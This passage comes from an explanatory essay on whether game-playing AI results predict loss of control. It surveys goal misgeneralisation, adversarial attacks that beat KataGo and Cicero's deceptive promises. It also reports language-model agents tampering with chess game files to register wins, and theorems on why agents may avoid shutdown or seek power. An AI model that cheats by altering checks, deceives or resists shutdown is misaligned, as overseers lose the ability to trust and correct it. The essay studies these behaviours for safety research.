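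The training levels could hardly have prevented this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a similar game, points out that on a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake does almost as well as one that values only chests. The difference becomes clear on a level with 10 keys and 3 chests.

The key-hoarding agent is a poor example of instrumental convergence, although its behavior looks a little like hoarding money or influence. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the agent worked out that keys would be useful later. Picking up keys had led to reward in training, and the agent kept collecting them when they no longer helped with anything.

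Langosco and colleagues also use "goal" in a limited sense, one that concerns behaviour and requires no inner wish. They compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes through a test level. The path has probability p_agt(τ) if the agent is pursuing some reward, and p_dev(τ) if it is an unoptimised device with no such aim. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent scores badly on the intended reward and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

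People could still stop these agents, which acted only inside short game levels, and could often correct them too. The CoinRun agent did far better when the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make an agent find them anywhere.

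Similar variety worked less well in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner. The agent kept relying on that location until they varied the cheese's position over quite a large region.

But people have to notice the problem before they can make such a correction. The CoinRun agent looked perfect on its training levels, and only someone who thought of moving the coin could have found the fault.

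### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a simple trick

Some faults persist even after people find them. KataGo, an open-source Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. It practised against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned KataGo's mistakes and very little about playing Go well.

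When KataGo played without search, an early attacker beat it in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely, so the researchers trained another attacker against the repaired program.

The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and often the estimate did not fall until one move before the capture.

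Amateurs could beat the attacker, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games, and even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. In ordinary play, KataGo is stronger than human players. No one beat it in an official game until July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won with a two-stone head start, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026).

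KataGo's developer began adding examples of the ring positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The second defence was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The last column below shows how often newly trained attackers beat each defended program when it used 65,536 search tries a move.

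| Defence | Wins by known attackers | Wins by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | None for the original attacker | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5%, with 512 search tries | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that one new attacker won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 tries a move, but only 27% at 65,536. Still, each defence worked far better against known attacks than against new ones.

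In a later paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined two types of network and cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 existing games, so the result doesn't show how the network would fare against an attacker trained to beat it.

In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer suggested that the program sees too few rings to learn from because they rarely form when it plays itself. The developer added that rings come in a vast number of varieties, and what the program learns about one does not carry over well enough to the rest.

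People could always switch KataGo off, but control also includes the ability to correct a system. The developer had complete access to the program, knew what the flaw was and had about 17 months to train it away, and the program never resisted correction. Yet the May 2024 version still lost to a new form of the same trick, and strangers could steer the program into losing.

### Cicero's promises

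Meta's Cicero was unusual among narrow systems because it talked to people. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so nobody has to keep a promise.

Cicero combined a planning program with a language model. The planner predicted what the other players would do and chose moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit those plans. Other programs filtered out messages that made no sense or revealed too much. Meta's researchers reported in Science in 2022 that Cicero played 40 games in an online league, scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players with more than one game.

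The researchers wanted Cicero to be largely honest and tied its messages to the moves it was planning at the time, but it still deceived other players. *AI deception*, a 2024 survey by Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues, examines the published games. In one, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they could attack.

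Cicero revised its plans constantly, so some of the promises it broke may have matched its plans when it made them and become false a few minutes later. This doesn't easily explain its promise to England, which came after its agreement with Germany. *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a 2024 study by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues, ran two dozen further games with human players and found that Cicero won through strategy but was poor at deception and persuasion.

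Meta could still stop Cicero. Cicero's servers once failed for ten minutes during a game, and it stopped playing. When it came back, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The reply was false, but it was the sort of thing human players write, and the language model had learned to imitate them.

Cicero offers some evidence on whether chess programs are safe more because of their narrow training or because they have a short list of possible outputs. It could write a huge variety of messages to real people, and there is no record of it using them to pursue anything outside the game. That fits the view that narrow training matters more. The evidence is thin, however, because filters screened its messages and only the other players received them.

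### What carries over to general systems

Imperfect objectives are likely to carry over to more general systems. The boat circled because points were easier to specify than a good race, and the CoinRun agent ran past the coin because two different goals fit its training levels equally well. Neither cause depends on the system being narrow. Most real tasks are harder to score than a boat race, and no set of training examples covers every situation.

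One advantage of general systems is that people can tell them in words what they want. But a system that understands the instruction "finish the race" may still have learned to do whatever scores well, so the instruction helps only if training also makes the system follow it.

Hidden weaknesses should carry over as well. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it ought to be one of the easier places to remove them. KataGo plays far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and training a program to win should correct habits that make it lose. They expect more open-ended applications to be harder to secure. Go programs may have weaknesses that other systems don't, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but this one has persisted, which is a good reason not to infer reliability from a high average score.

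Game programs are a poor guide to how much power superior intelligence would bring. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, an online essay, estimates that AlphaZero would lose to a grandmaster if it started without its queen, so even vast skill may not make up for a bad position. Commenters objected that chess leaves little room for new ideas. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe gives no advantage over a careful child, while a more complicated setting might reward intelligence much more. Another commenter thought the returns to intelligence might shrink faster in complicated settings, and chess cannot settle which view is right.

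The record contains no example of a system with a motive to resist correction. The boat, the key collector, KataGo and Cicero all went wrong, but none is known to have tried to keep people from intervening. Their failures therefore don't support a forecast that general systems will resist. They don't rule it out either, because these systems had little or no way to learn that people might intervene. Langosco and colleagues warn that a system skilfully pursuing the wrong goal may seek power and deceive its operators. Their experiments show that a system can skilfully pursue the wrong goal, but they rely on theoretical work for the claim about power-seeking.

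## What changes when an agent with a computer is asked to win the same game

In 2025 researchers began testing what language-model agents do when asked to win at chess with options beyond making legal moves. A language model is a program trained to produce text. In these agents, the model is connected to software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results.

### The engine and the agent compared

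| | Chess engine (AlphaZero) | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | The current and recent positions, whose turn it is, castling rights and move counters | Written instructions and anything the computer displays, such as lists of files and error messages |
| What it can output | One of 1,968 moves | Any text, including any command the computer will run |
| What it knows of the world | Chess | Much of what people have written, including how computers work and how strong Stockfish is |
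| How long it persists | Until the game ends | For as many steps as its operators allow, carrying notes and a plan from one step to the next |
| What its training rewarded | Good results in legal games | Text like that written by humans, then answers that people or automatic checks scored highly |

A chess engine operates in what *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) calls "a reduced, abstracted world". The agent has far more knowledge of everything outside chess, but it usually plays chess much worse. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), seven language models played weakened versions of Stockfish by choosing from a list of candidate moves. Five of the models typically ended up in positions as hopeless as those reached by playing random moves.

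Those seven models also contained knowledge of files and commands, but a player that can only pick from a list can't use it. The safety of a short list of outputs depends on how people connect the player to the game, so a language model can have it too.

### Palisade's chess experiment

Palisade Research, a Californian organisation that studies the risk of losing control of AI, removed that restriction. Its researchers Alexander Bondarenko, Denis Volk, Dmitrii Volkov and Jeffrey Ladish had language models play Black against Stockfish. According to Morris (2025), in *Sore loser*, the models entered their moves through a shell, a text window that can run other programs on the same computer. The models could also access the files that ran the game.

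The instruction began "Your task is to win against a powerful chess engine", followed by how to submit moves and directions to "take a look around", start a game and play as Black. None of the models could beat the engine, Stockfish, in a fair game.

Some models tampered with the game instead. Time magazine reported in February 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to do so in 37% of trials and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 11%. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Most of o1-preview's attempts failed, and it won 6% of its games this way, according to Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*.

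Palisade revised the paper that August. According to the later figures, given in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026), o1-preview tampered in 36% of 123 runs. With that many runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 45%. The revision also covered a newer OpenAI model, o3, which tampered in 88% of its runs and never won a game fairly.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, almost never tampered under the standard instruction. When the researchers told them that Stockfish was "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion", both tampered more than two-thirds of the time, as Klein reports in *Sign Of Real Intelligence*. Even the standard wording may have had some of this effect. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the researchers suspected that the word "powerful" alone was enough to make o1-preview tamper.

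The experiment shows AI systems going outside the task their designers had in mind, but not escaping human control. The researchers could end any run, and they did not test whether a model would resist. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), a study of power-seeking in AI agents, says the chess result was not loss of control because it happened in a controlled setting. Palisade itself wrote that AI was not yet near the scenario in the Terminator films, though it worried that companies were deploying AI faster than anyone could make it safe.

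### Did the instruction invite tampering?

David Joerg, head of special projects at Chess.com, blamed the instruction. He told Klein that AI "isn't malicious—it's just extremely literal," and that if people ask it to get from one place to another without banning jetpacks, they shouldn't be surprised when it builds one.

A critic who debated the paper online with Palisade's staff made a more detailed case. Most people, the critic argued, take "hacking" a chess game to mean entering a system without permission, getting past its security and gaining an advantage everyone would call unfair. Palisade had given the models access to the files, protected none of them and suggested that the models look around. It never told them that they were in a tournament or that anyone was measuring their chess skill. A person in the same position might reasonably take the task for a lateral-thinking puzzle.

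A Palisade staff member replied that several other models, including the finished version of o1, had received the same instruction and had not tampered. Others added that people already give agents vague orders along with full access to a computer. For example, a programmer may tell an agent to keep working until some failing tests pass. One participant compared the result to the agent in CoastRunners that drove its boat in circles for points, because that agent had also done well at a badly specified task.

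The critic is right that the word "cheat" implies a rule nobody had stated. That weakens the experiment as evidence about what the models were trying to do. It weakens the experiment much less as a warning, because people who give agents real work will often leave rules unstated too.

Some participants also distrusted Palisade because it wants to warn the public about AI and chooses experiments likely to help it do so. The staff member answered that the group publishes its transcripts and code, and that it doesn't consider current models dangerous in the ways that worry it most. The transcripts let others check that the tampering happened, but they can't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use, because Palisade picked a setting where it expected to find some.

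*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that the design is also limited because it sets honesty against reaching the goal. A model that must either lose or tamper cannot show that it would have preferred a third option.

### A wish to win or a literal reading

In *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) adapted Palisade's set-up for chess and for a larger version of tic-tac-toe, and gave the models a third option, buying hints. In the tic-tac-toe version, a win earned 10 points, while a draw or a loss deducted 1. A model that bought a 7-point hint and won would finish with 3 points. With an 11-point hint, it would finish with −1, the same as if it had lost without buying one.

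The team ran each game 20 times at each point charge for hints, with GPT-5, o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When the charge was low, the models tended to buy hints. As it rose, they bought fewer and cheated more, and at 11 points they almost never bought one.

A system that was only maximizing points would have cheated no matter how many points a hint required, because cheating didn't reduce its score. Something therefore discouraged these models from cheating, but not enough when a hint required many points. The team doesn't know what it was. Three smaller or older models often bought hints even at 11 points, so the pattern may appear only in models able to follow the scoring.

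GPT-5 sometimes recognised that cheating was unwelcome, which it shouldn't have done if it was simply reading its instructions literally. The team took one game in which GPT-5 had just lost a practice round and restarted it from that point 200 times. GPT-5 cheated in 43 of the continuations. In at least ten of those, it had expressed doubts in the published summary of its reasoning about whether this was fair or allowed.

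Other summaries described the game as something that might be a puzzle whose intended solution was the exploit. The summaries are incomplete and may misrepresent the reasoning behind them. So GPT-5 had some idea of what people wanted in at least some runs, but the evidence falls well short of showing that it wished to win at any cost.

Changing the instruction also tests the two explanations. A system that follows instructions literally should stop cheating when told not to, while one determined to win should continue. Researchers who reran Palisade's test in 2025 found that o3 tampered in 72% of games under the original wording and in 12% when they added "Please don't cheat". The drop favours the literal explanation, but that explanation doesn't account for the 12% of games in which o3 still tampered.

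Newer models are just as sensitive to wording. *CheatBench* (2026) repeated a chess test by Goodhart Labs in which the designers left a chess engine within the agent's reach. Consulting it during the game counts as cheating. The original prompt said the test would measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do by its own play. *CheatBench* replaced that sentence with one about measuring the agent's "chess ability with other players".

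| Model | Cheated under the original prompt | Cheated under the changed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30% | 0% |

Most of the cheating disappeared once the new sentence removed the impossible demand, even though it did not forbid anything. The new sentence may also have made it clearer that the test was about the agent's own chess.

A small pilot, echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* (September 2026), tried a general appeal to honesty instead. GPT-6 Astra used the opponent's engine in 3 of 10 ordinary games. It did so in none of the 10 games that opened with a 95-word agreement about honesty and integrity, and lost them all. The difference could easily be luck. If the agreement had no effect, all three cheating games would still land in the ordinary group about one time in ten:

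(10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 0.105

These results matter for control because they measure steerability, or how far a deliberate intervention changes a system's behaviour in the intended direction. One sentence changed GPT-6 Astra's behaviour a great deal, and by December 2026 the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were cheating far less on complex tasks, as Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. But someone has to know which sentence to change. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found that forbidding a particular exploit reduced its use but did not always end it. They expect such warnings to work less well in practice because nobody can list every exploit beforehand.

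### Why the same objective led somewhere else

Both AlphaZero and o3 had the objective of winning at chess. AlphaZero could pursue it only by choosing moves, but o3 could also change the record of the game and the program that ran it, so it could be recorded as the winner without outplaying its opponent.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a system chooses whichever course gives it the better prospect of a recorded win. Let *f* be its chance of winning by fair play, *t* its chance of winning by tampering, and *c* whatever counts against tampering, such as an instruction not to cheat, measured on a scale where a win is worth 1. The system tampers if

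t − c > f

Against full-strength Stockfish, *f* is about 0. If tampering works about one time in six, as it did for o1-preview, *t* is about 0.17, and the system will tamper unless *c* is at least that large. Against an opponent it beats half the time, *f* is 0.5, and the same system will play fairly even if *c* is 0. Real models may not calculate like this, but the hint experiment produced the same general pattern.

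A wider range of possible actions can also help an agent play better chess. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes an agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, that could write programs and keep them for later games. In one game it chose its moves without an engine, gave away a pawn and lost to a weakened Stockfish. In a later game it used a chess engine it had written to choose every move, and won by checkmate.

Letting an engine choose the moves counted as an achievement in that study but as cheating in the Goodhart Labs test. Whether an action breaks the rules of a task depends on what people wanted from the task, which a list of permitted commands doesn't specify.

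### Which property did the work

Tampering required the wider action space, but having it was not enough. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same access as o1-preview but almost never tampered with the game until the researchers changed the prompt.

Knowledge of the world was necessary too, since a player that has never encountered a computer file can't plan to change one. A model's beliefs about its chances also seem to have mattered. The game's files identified the opponent as Stockfish, although Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it’s losing* states that these models don't "know" they can't beat a dedicated engine. Kroiz and colleagues hid the opponent's identity in their own version in case it discouraged the models. They found that o3 and GPT-5 cheated more after losing a practice game than after winning one, but merely telling o3 that it had lost made little difference.

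In Palisade's experiment, models with the same access and the same instruction behaved very differently, so something about the models mattered. Reinforcement learning on hard problems may have taught the reasoning models to keep trying until something worked, but those models may also have been better at noticing that tampering was possible. The experiment can't isolate the effect of training, because Palisade compared finished products that differed in both respects and in many others.

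Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues came closer by comparing four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further, mainly with reinforcement learning. The researchers measured how often each model exploited flaws in eight tasks, none of them chess. The further-trained model did so more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. DeepSeek R1, one of the two models that had tampered unprompted in Palisade's early runs, exploited flaws at least 56% more often than the model it was trained from.

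Even this comparison doesn't separate skill from persistence, because some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. The researchers also couldn't tell whether training had directly rewarded similar exploits or had taught a general style of reasoning that led to them.

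## Whether almost any goal makes power worth seeking

A language model that edits a chess file has found a way to achieve a goal that somebody gave it. The instrumental convergence thesis is much broader, since it concerns means that help achieve almost any goal. If it is true, even an agent with a harmless goal has a reason to resist correction and gain influence, and a more capable agent will be better at both.

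### Omohundro's chess robot

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro presented this idea at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, using a chess robot as his example. He argued that unless people designed the robot very carefully, it would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. In the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he compares the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

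Omohundro begins by defining an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve it. A chess-playing robot can't play once it is switched off, so letting someone switch it off is a poor action by that standard. More energy, matter and computing time would help it with chess, as they would with almost any other goal. The robot also has a reason to protect its goal from change. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them, after which it works against everything it used to value. This matters for control because correcting a system often means changing its goals.

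Omohundro also explained why he expected capable systems to have consistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, spending money and never getting anywhere better. He argued that a system that could rewrite itself would remove such flaws until it behaved as if it were maximising *expected utility*. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

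The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its name and standard wording in 2012. He listed five convergent means: staying in existence, keeping one's goals, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. He combined instrumental convergence with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. As Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence*, orthogonality means that people can't assume a superintelligence will want what they want, while convergence suggests that it will want survival and resources anyway. Bostrom thought the two ideas together gave some reason to fear catastrophe as the default outcome.

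Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, complained that very smart people still rejected the argument, although his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it. The argument is short, but it assumes without saying so that the robot can take account of being switched off and that it cares about future games.

### Turner's theorem

Some critics think people who expect AI to seek power are projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe an agent's surroundings as a finite set of *states*, or situations it can be in. In each state the agent takes an *action*, which leads to another state, perhaps with some randomness. A *reward function* gives every state s a number, R(s), that measures how good it is for the agent to be there. A *policy* is a rule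 for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy yields as much reward as possible.

The agent may value later rewards less than immediate ones. A discount rate, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1 sets how much less. A reward received *t* steps from now counts γ^t times as much as one received now. An agent with γ near 0 is short-sighted, and one with γ near 1 is patient.

The group defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it in a state *s*, they take many possible reward functions, work out how well an optimal agent starting from *s* would do under each one, and average the results:

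POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it starts in. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

The theorem also depends on what "most reward functions" means. The group takes any reward function and lists every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. It then counts how many of these shuffled versions each action is best under. An action is best for "most" reward functions if, whichever rewards the group starts with, no other action has a higher count.

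### A robot at a junction

A hypothetical warehouse robot is at a junction. If it turns left, it enters a bay where the staff switch it off for good. If it turns right, it enters a corridor with three rooms, and it can stay in any one of them forever. Each of the four places where it can end up has a reward drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. The robot maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only its final location matters.

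The best policy turns left only if the bay has the highest of the four rewards. Because all four come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the bay wins with probability 1/4. The best policy avoids shutdown with probability 3/4. With *n* rooms instead of three,

P(avoids shutdown) = n / (n + 1)

That is 50% for one room, 90% for nine and 99% for ninety-nine.

Shuffling the rewards gives the same answer without random draws. Suppose the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four places, and the 4 goes to a room in 18 of them, so the assignments favor the rooms by 18 to 6.

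Turning right also leads to more power by the group's measure. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bay has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the corridor has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. The robot usually avoids the bay because the bay is only one place and the best place is usually somewhere else, not because the calculation gives the robot an instinct to survive.

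Patience matters too. Suppose the corridor has a reward from the same even distribution, and the robot discounts later rewards. Its chance of turning right is then

1/2 + γ/4

A robot that cares only about its next step compares the bay with the corridor and is equally likely to choose either. At γ = 0.9, the chance of turning right is 72.5%, and it approaches 75% as γ approaches 1. An agent with a short horizon has less reason to avoid shutdown, though it would also be less useful for long projects.

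Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result for patient agents. They illustrate it with a position in the video game Pac-Man where going left would run the player into a ghost. Death leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. If one keeps the maze and the ghosts but replaces the game's scoring with other reward functions, most of them make it best not to go left.

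The formula n/(n + 1) gives the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown, and it comes close to 1 in a large world. This doesn't prove that loss of control is inevitable. Developers don't pick rewards at random, so the share isn't the probability that a real system will avoid shutdown. If developers gave the bay the highest reward, the robot would go there however many rooms the warehouse had.

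The group also notes that the theorem assumes the agent can see the whole state of its surroundings and covers only optimal policies, while real systems, even superhuman ones, are rarely optimal. The group does not know when seeking POWER would take power away from anyone else. It conjectures, but has not proved, that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

### Why the result disappears on a chessboard

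The robot avoids the bay because the bay is on its list of states and one of its actions leads there. Suppose instead that an agent's list contains only chess positions. No position represents an unplugged computer, so no reward function can rank being unplugged above or below anything else, and shuffling the rewards only moves them from one chess position to another. The theorem may still have implications for which positions the agent will tend to steer towards, but not for whether it will avoid being unplugged.

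Adding shutdown to the list isn't enough if the agent can't influence it. Suppose there is a probability *p* that an engineer will unplug the computer, whatever move the program makes. If a move *a* is worth V(a) when play continues, and being unplugged is worth *k*, then the move's overall value is

(1 − p) × V(a) + p × k

The last term is the same for every move, so it doesn't change which move is best. With a 30% risk of interruption and *k* = −1, moves worth 0.60 and 0.50 become worth 0.12 and 0.05. Even if the program gave being unplugged the worst possible score, it would still choose the same move.

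The Dutch research project Responsible Intelligent Systems reached a similar conclusion without mathematics. Its essay *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of possibilities its designers gave it to search. The essay accepts that this argument fails if designers enlarge the set. It warns that anyone who teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people should not be surprised if the drone kills its opponent.

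This disagrees with Omohundro less than the essay suggests. He defined an intelligent system as one that acts in the world, and his robot could act on other machines and on people. AlphaZero could not act on either. He was wrong to suggest that chess alone was enough to create the danger. A language-model agent with a command line is closer to his robot, because it may be able to observe and change the programs that keep it running. Turner's condition can therefore hold for open-ended agents even though it fails for game programs.

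### Power as a wider range of choices

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more general version of the argument. His agents make a series of choices that, together with chance, determine one final outcome, rather than collecting rewards at each step. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent has more power, in his sense, when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

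Survival is the clearest case. An agent that no longer exists can't influence anything, so it faces a single lottery over outcomes. A surviving agent could do nothing and face roughly the same lottery, or it could choose another. Survival therefore gives an agent at least as much power as destruction does, and usually more. Free information has a similar advantage, since an agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway.

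Tarsney then asks what people should expect an agent to choose if they know nothing about its goals. He assumes that the agent is no more likely to value one outcome highly than another, that any pattern of values is possible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the wider range if it contains every lottery in the narrower one and at least one more. If the wider range extends beyond the narrower one in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Extra money or computing power might have roughly this effect, because it can raise the chance of success at almost anything. The agent would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

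In that precise sense, power is a convergent goal. But Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. In his proof, an agent chooses between two kinds of influence over ten possible outcomes. With a *veto*, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. With a *boost*, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, with a probability of 3/12 rather than 1/12.

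| Agent | Expected utility with a veto | Expected utility with a boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please takes the veto to avoid the single bad outcome, while one that is hard to please takes the boost to pursue the single good outcome. Nobody can say which option gives more power, or which one an agent will choose, without knowing something about its goals.

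In most real choices, neither option contains everything the other offers. Someone who runs for president, for example, gains influence but gives up a quiet life. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence may predict little about agents in a complicated world where nobody can hope for complete control.

### Why capability matters

The exception is *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any possible lottery, so no goal gives it a reason to prefer less power, as long as it gives up nothing to get it. The veto and the boost can't be ranked against each other, but absolute power is at least as good as either for every agent. Nobody could have absolute power in practice, but Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

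Capability matters to this argument because a much more capable agent might have a real chance of gaining near-absolute power. A weak agent can't realistically hope for that, so it faces only the choices that are hard to rank.

A simple calculation shows how large the chance would have to be. Let the agent's best outcome be worth 1 and its worst be worth 0. It can expect *q* if it leaves power alone and *f* if it tries to take power and fails, where *f* is less than *q*. If it succeeds, it can secure its best outcome, worth 1. An attempt is worthwhile if its probability of success, *s*, satisfies

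s > (q − f) / (1 − f)

| Value of leaving power alone (*q*) | Value after a failed attempt (*f*) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 0 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 20% |

An agent that already expects to get nearly everything it wants will take the risk only if it is almost certain of success, while one that expects little will accept much lower odds. The consequences of failure also matter. In the last row, people respond weakly to a failed attempt, so the agent has little to lose by trying.

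Greater capability raises *s*, which makes an attempt more attractive. It can also raise *q*, since a more capable agent may achieve more by permitted means. If an agent can cure a disease in an ordinary laboratory, it has less to gain from taking over the hospital. Which effect is larger depends on the goal and the circumstances, so greater capability doesn't push every agent towards power.

The calculation assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and has no objection to power-seeking itself. Tarsney makes the first assumption because it is standard, but he is sceptical of the argument, similar to Omohundro's, that any sufficiently optimised agent must maximise expected utility. He also allows that an agent might be so averse to seeking power that the aversion outweighs any benefit. If nothing is known about an agent's goals, he suggests, it is as likely to be attracted to power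 as averse to it, so the two possibilities might cancel out.

One agent's power also doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. People who insist on being able to switch an AI system off are in that position with any system that wants to keep running.

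### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad, whose critique of Carlsmith's premises concentrates on instrumental convergence, divides the idea into three claims:

1. Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its own power.

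Each claim is stronger than the one before, and only the third supports a forecast of permanent disempowerment. Thorstad uses money to illustrate the gaps between the claims. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone who wants money also wants to rule the world to get it.

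Sharadin (2024) points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the first claim needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and argues that the existing accounts don't support the dangerous version of the thesis.

Gallow questions the step from saying that something would help an agent achieve its goals to saying that the agent will probably pursue it. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to pursue it, because he might fail and he values the time it would take more than the money. A superintelligence whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to invent new technology first, since that would delay the milk.

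Some people answer that power would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't know what is costly for a superintelligence without knowing its desires. An agent devoted to calculating the digits of π might count every hour spent conquering the world as a cost. This is a fair warning about the word "cost", but greater capability would still make an attempt at power faster and more likely to succeed, and speed and the chance of success matter for many goals.

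Gallow also tests the thesis mathematically. Like Tarsney, he supposes that an agent's desires are random, but he lets them cover everything about how events unfold, including which action the agent takes. In a single choice between two actions, such as seizing resources or leaving them alone, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one.

He finds a bias towards keeping choices open when one choice leads to others. Suppose an agent is offered ten different prizes, one a day, and must either take the day's prize and end the game or wait for the next. If it cares only about which prize it gets, it will wait on the first day 90% of the time, because, by the same arithmetic as in the warehouse, the first prize is the best of the ten only 10% of the time.

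Gallow finds a similar bias towards preserving desires. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will certainly make it choose *a*. The three possible results are keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, or changing them and getting *a*. If the agent's present desires assign each result a value drawn independently from the same distribution, then two-thirds of the time the best result is one in which it keeps its desires. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list and accepts that such an agent may be unlikely to let people shut it down in order to change its desires. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

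The third bias is towards actions that leave less to chance. Gallow doesn't think this bias helps Bostrom's case because, for example, the results of enhancing one's own intelligence may be very hard to predict.

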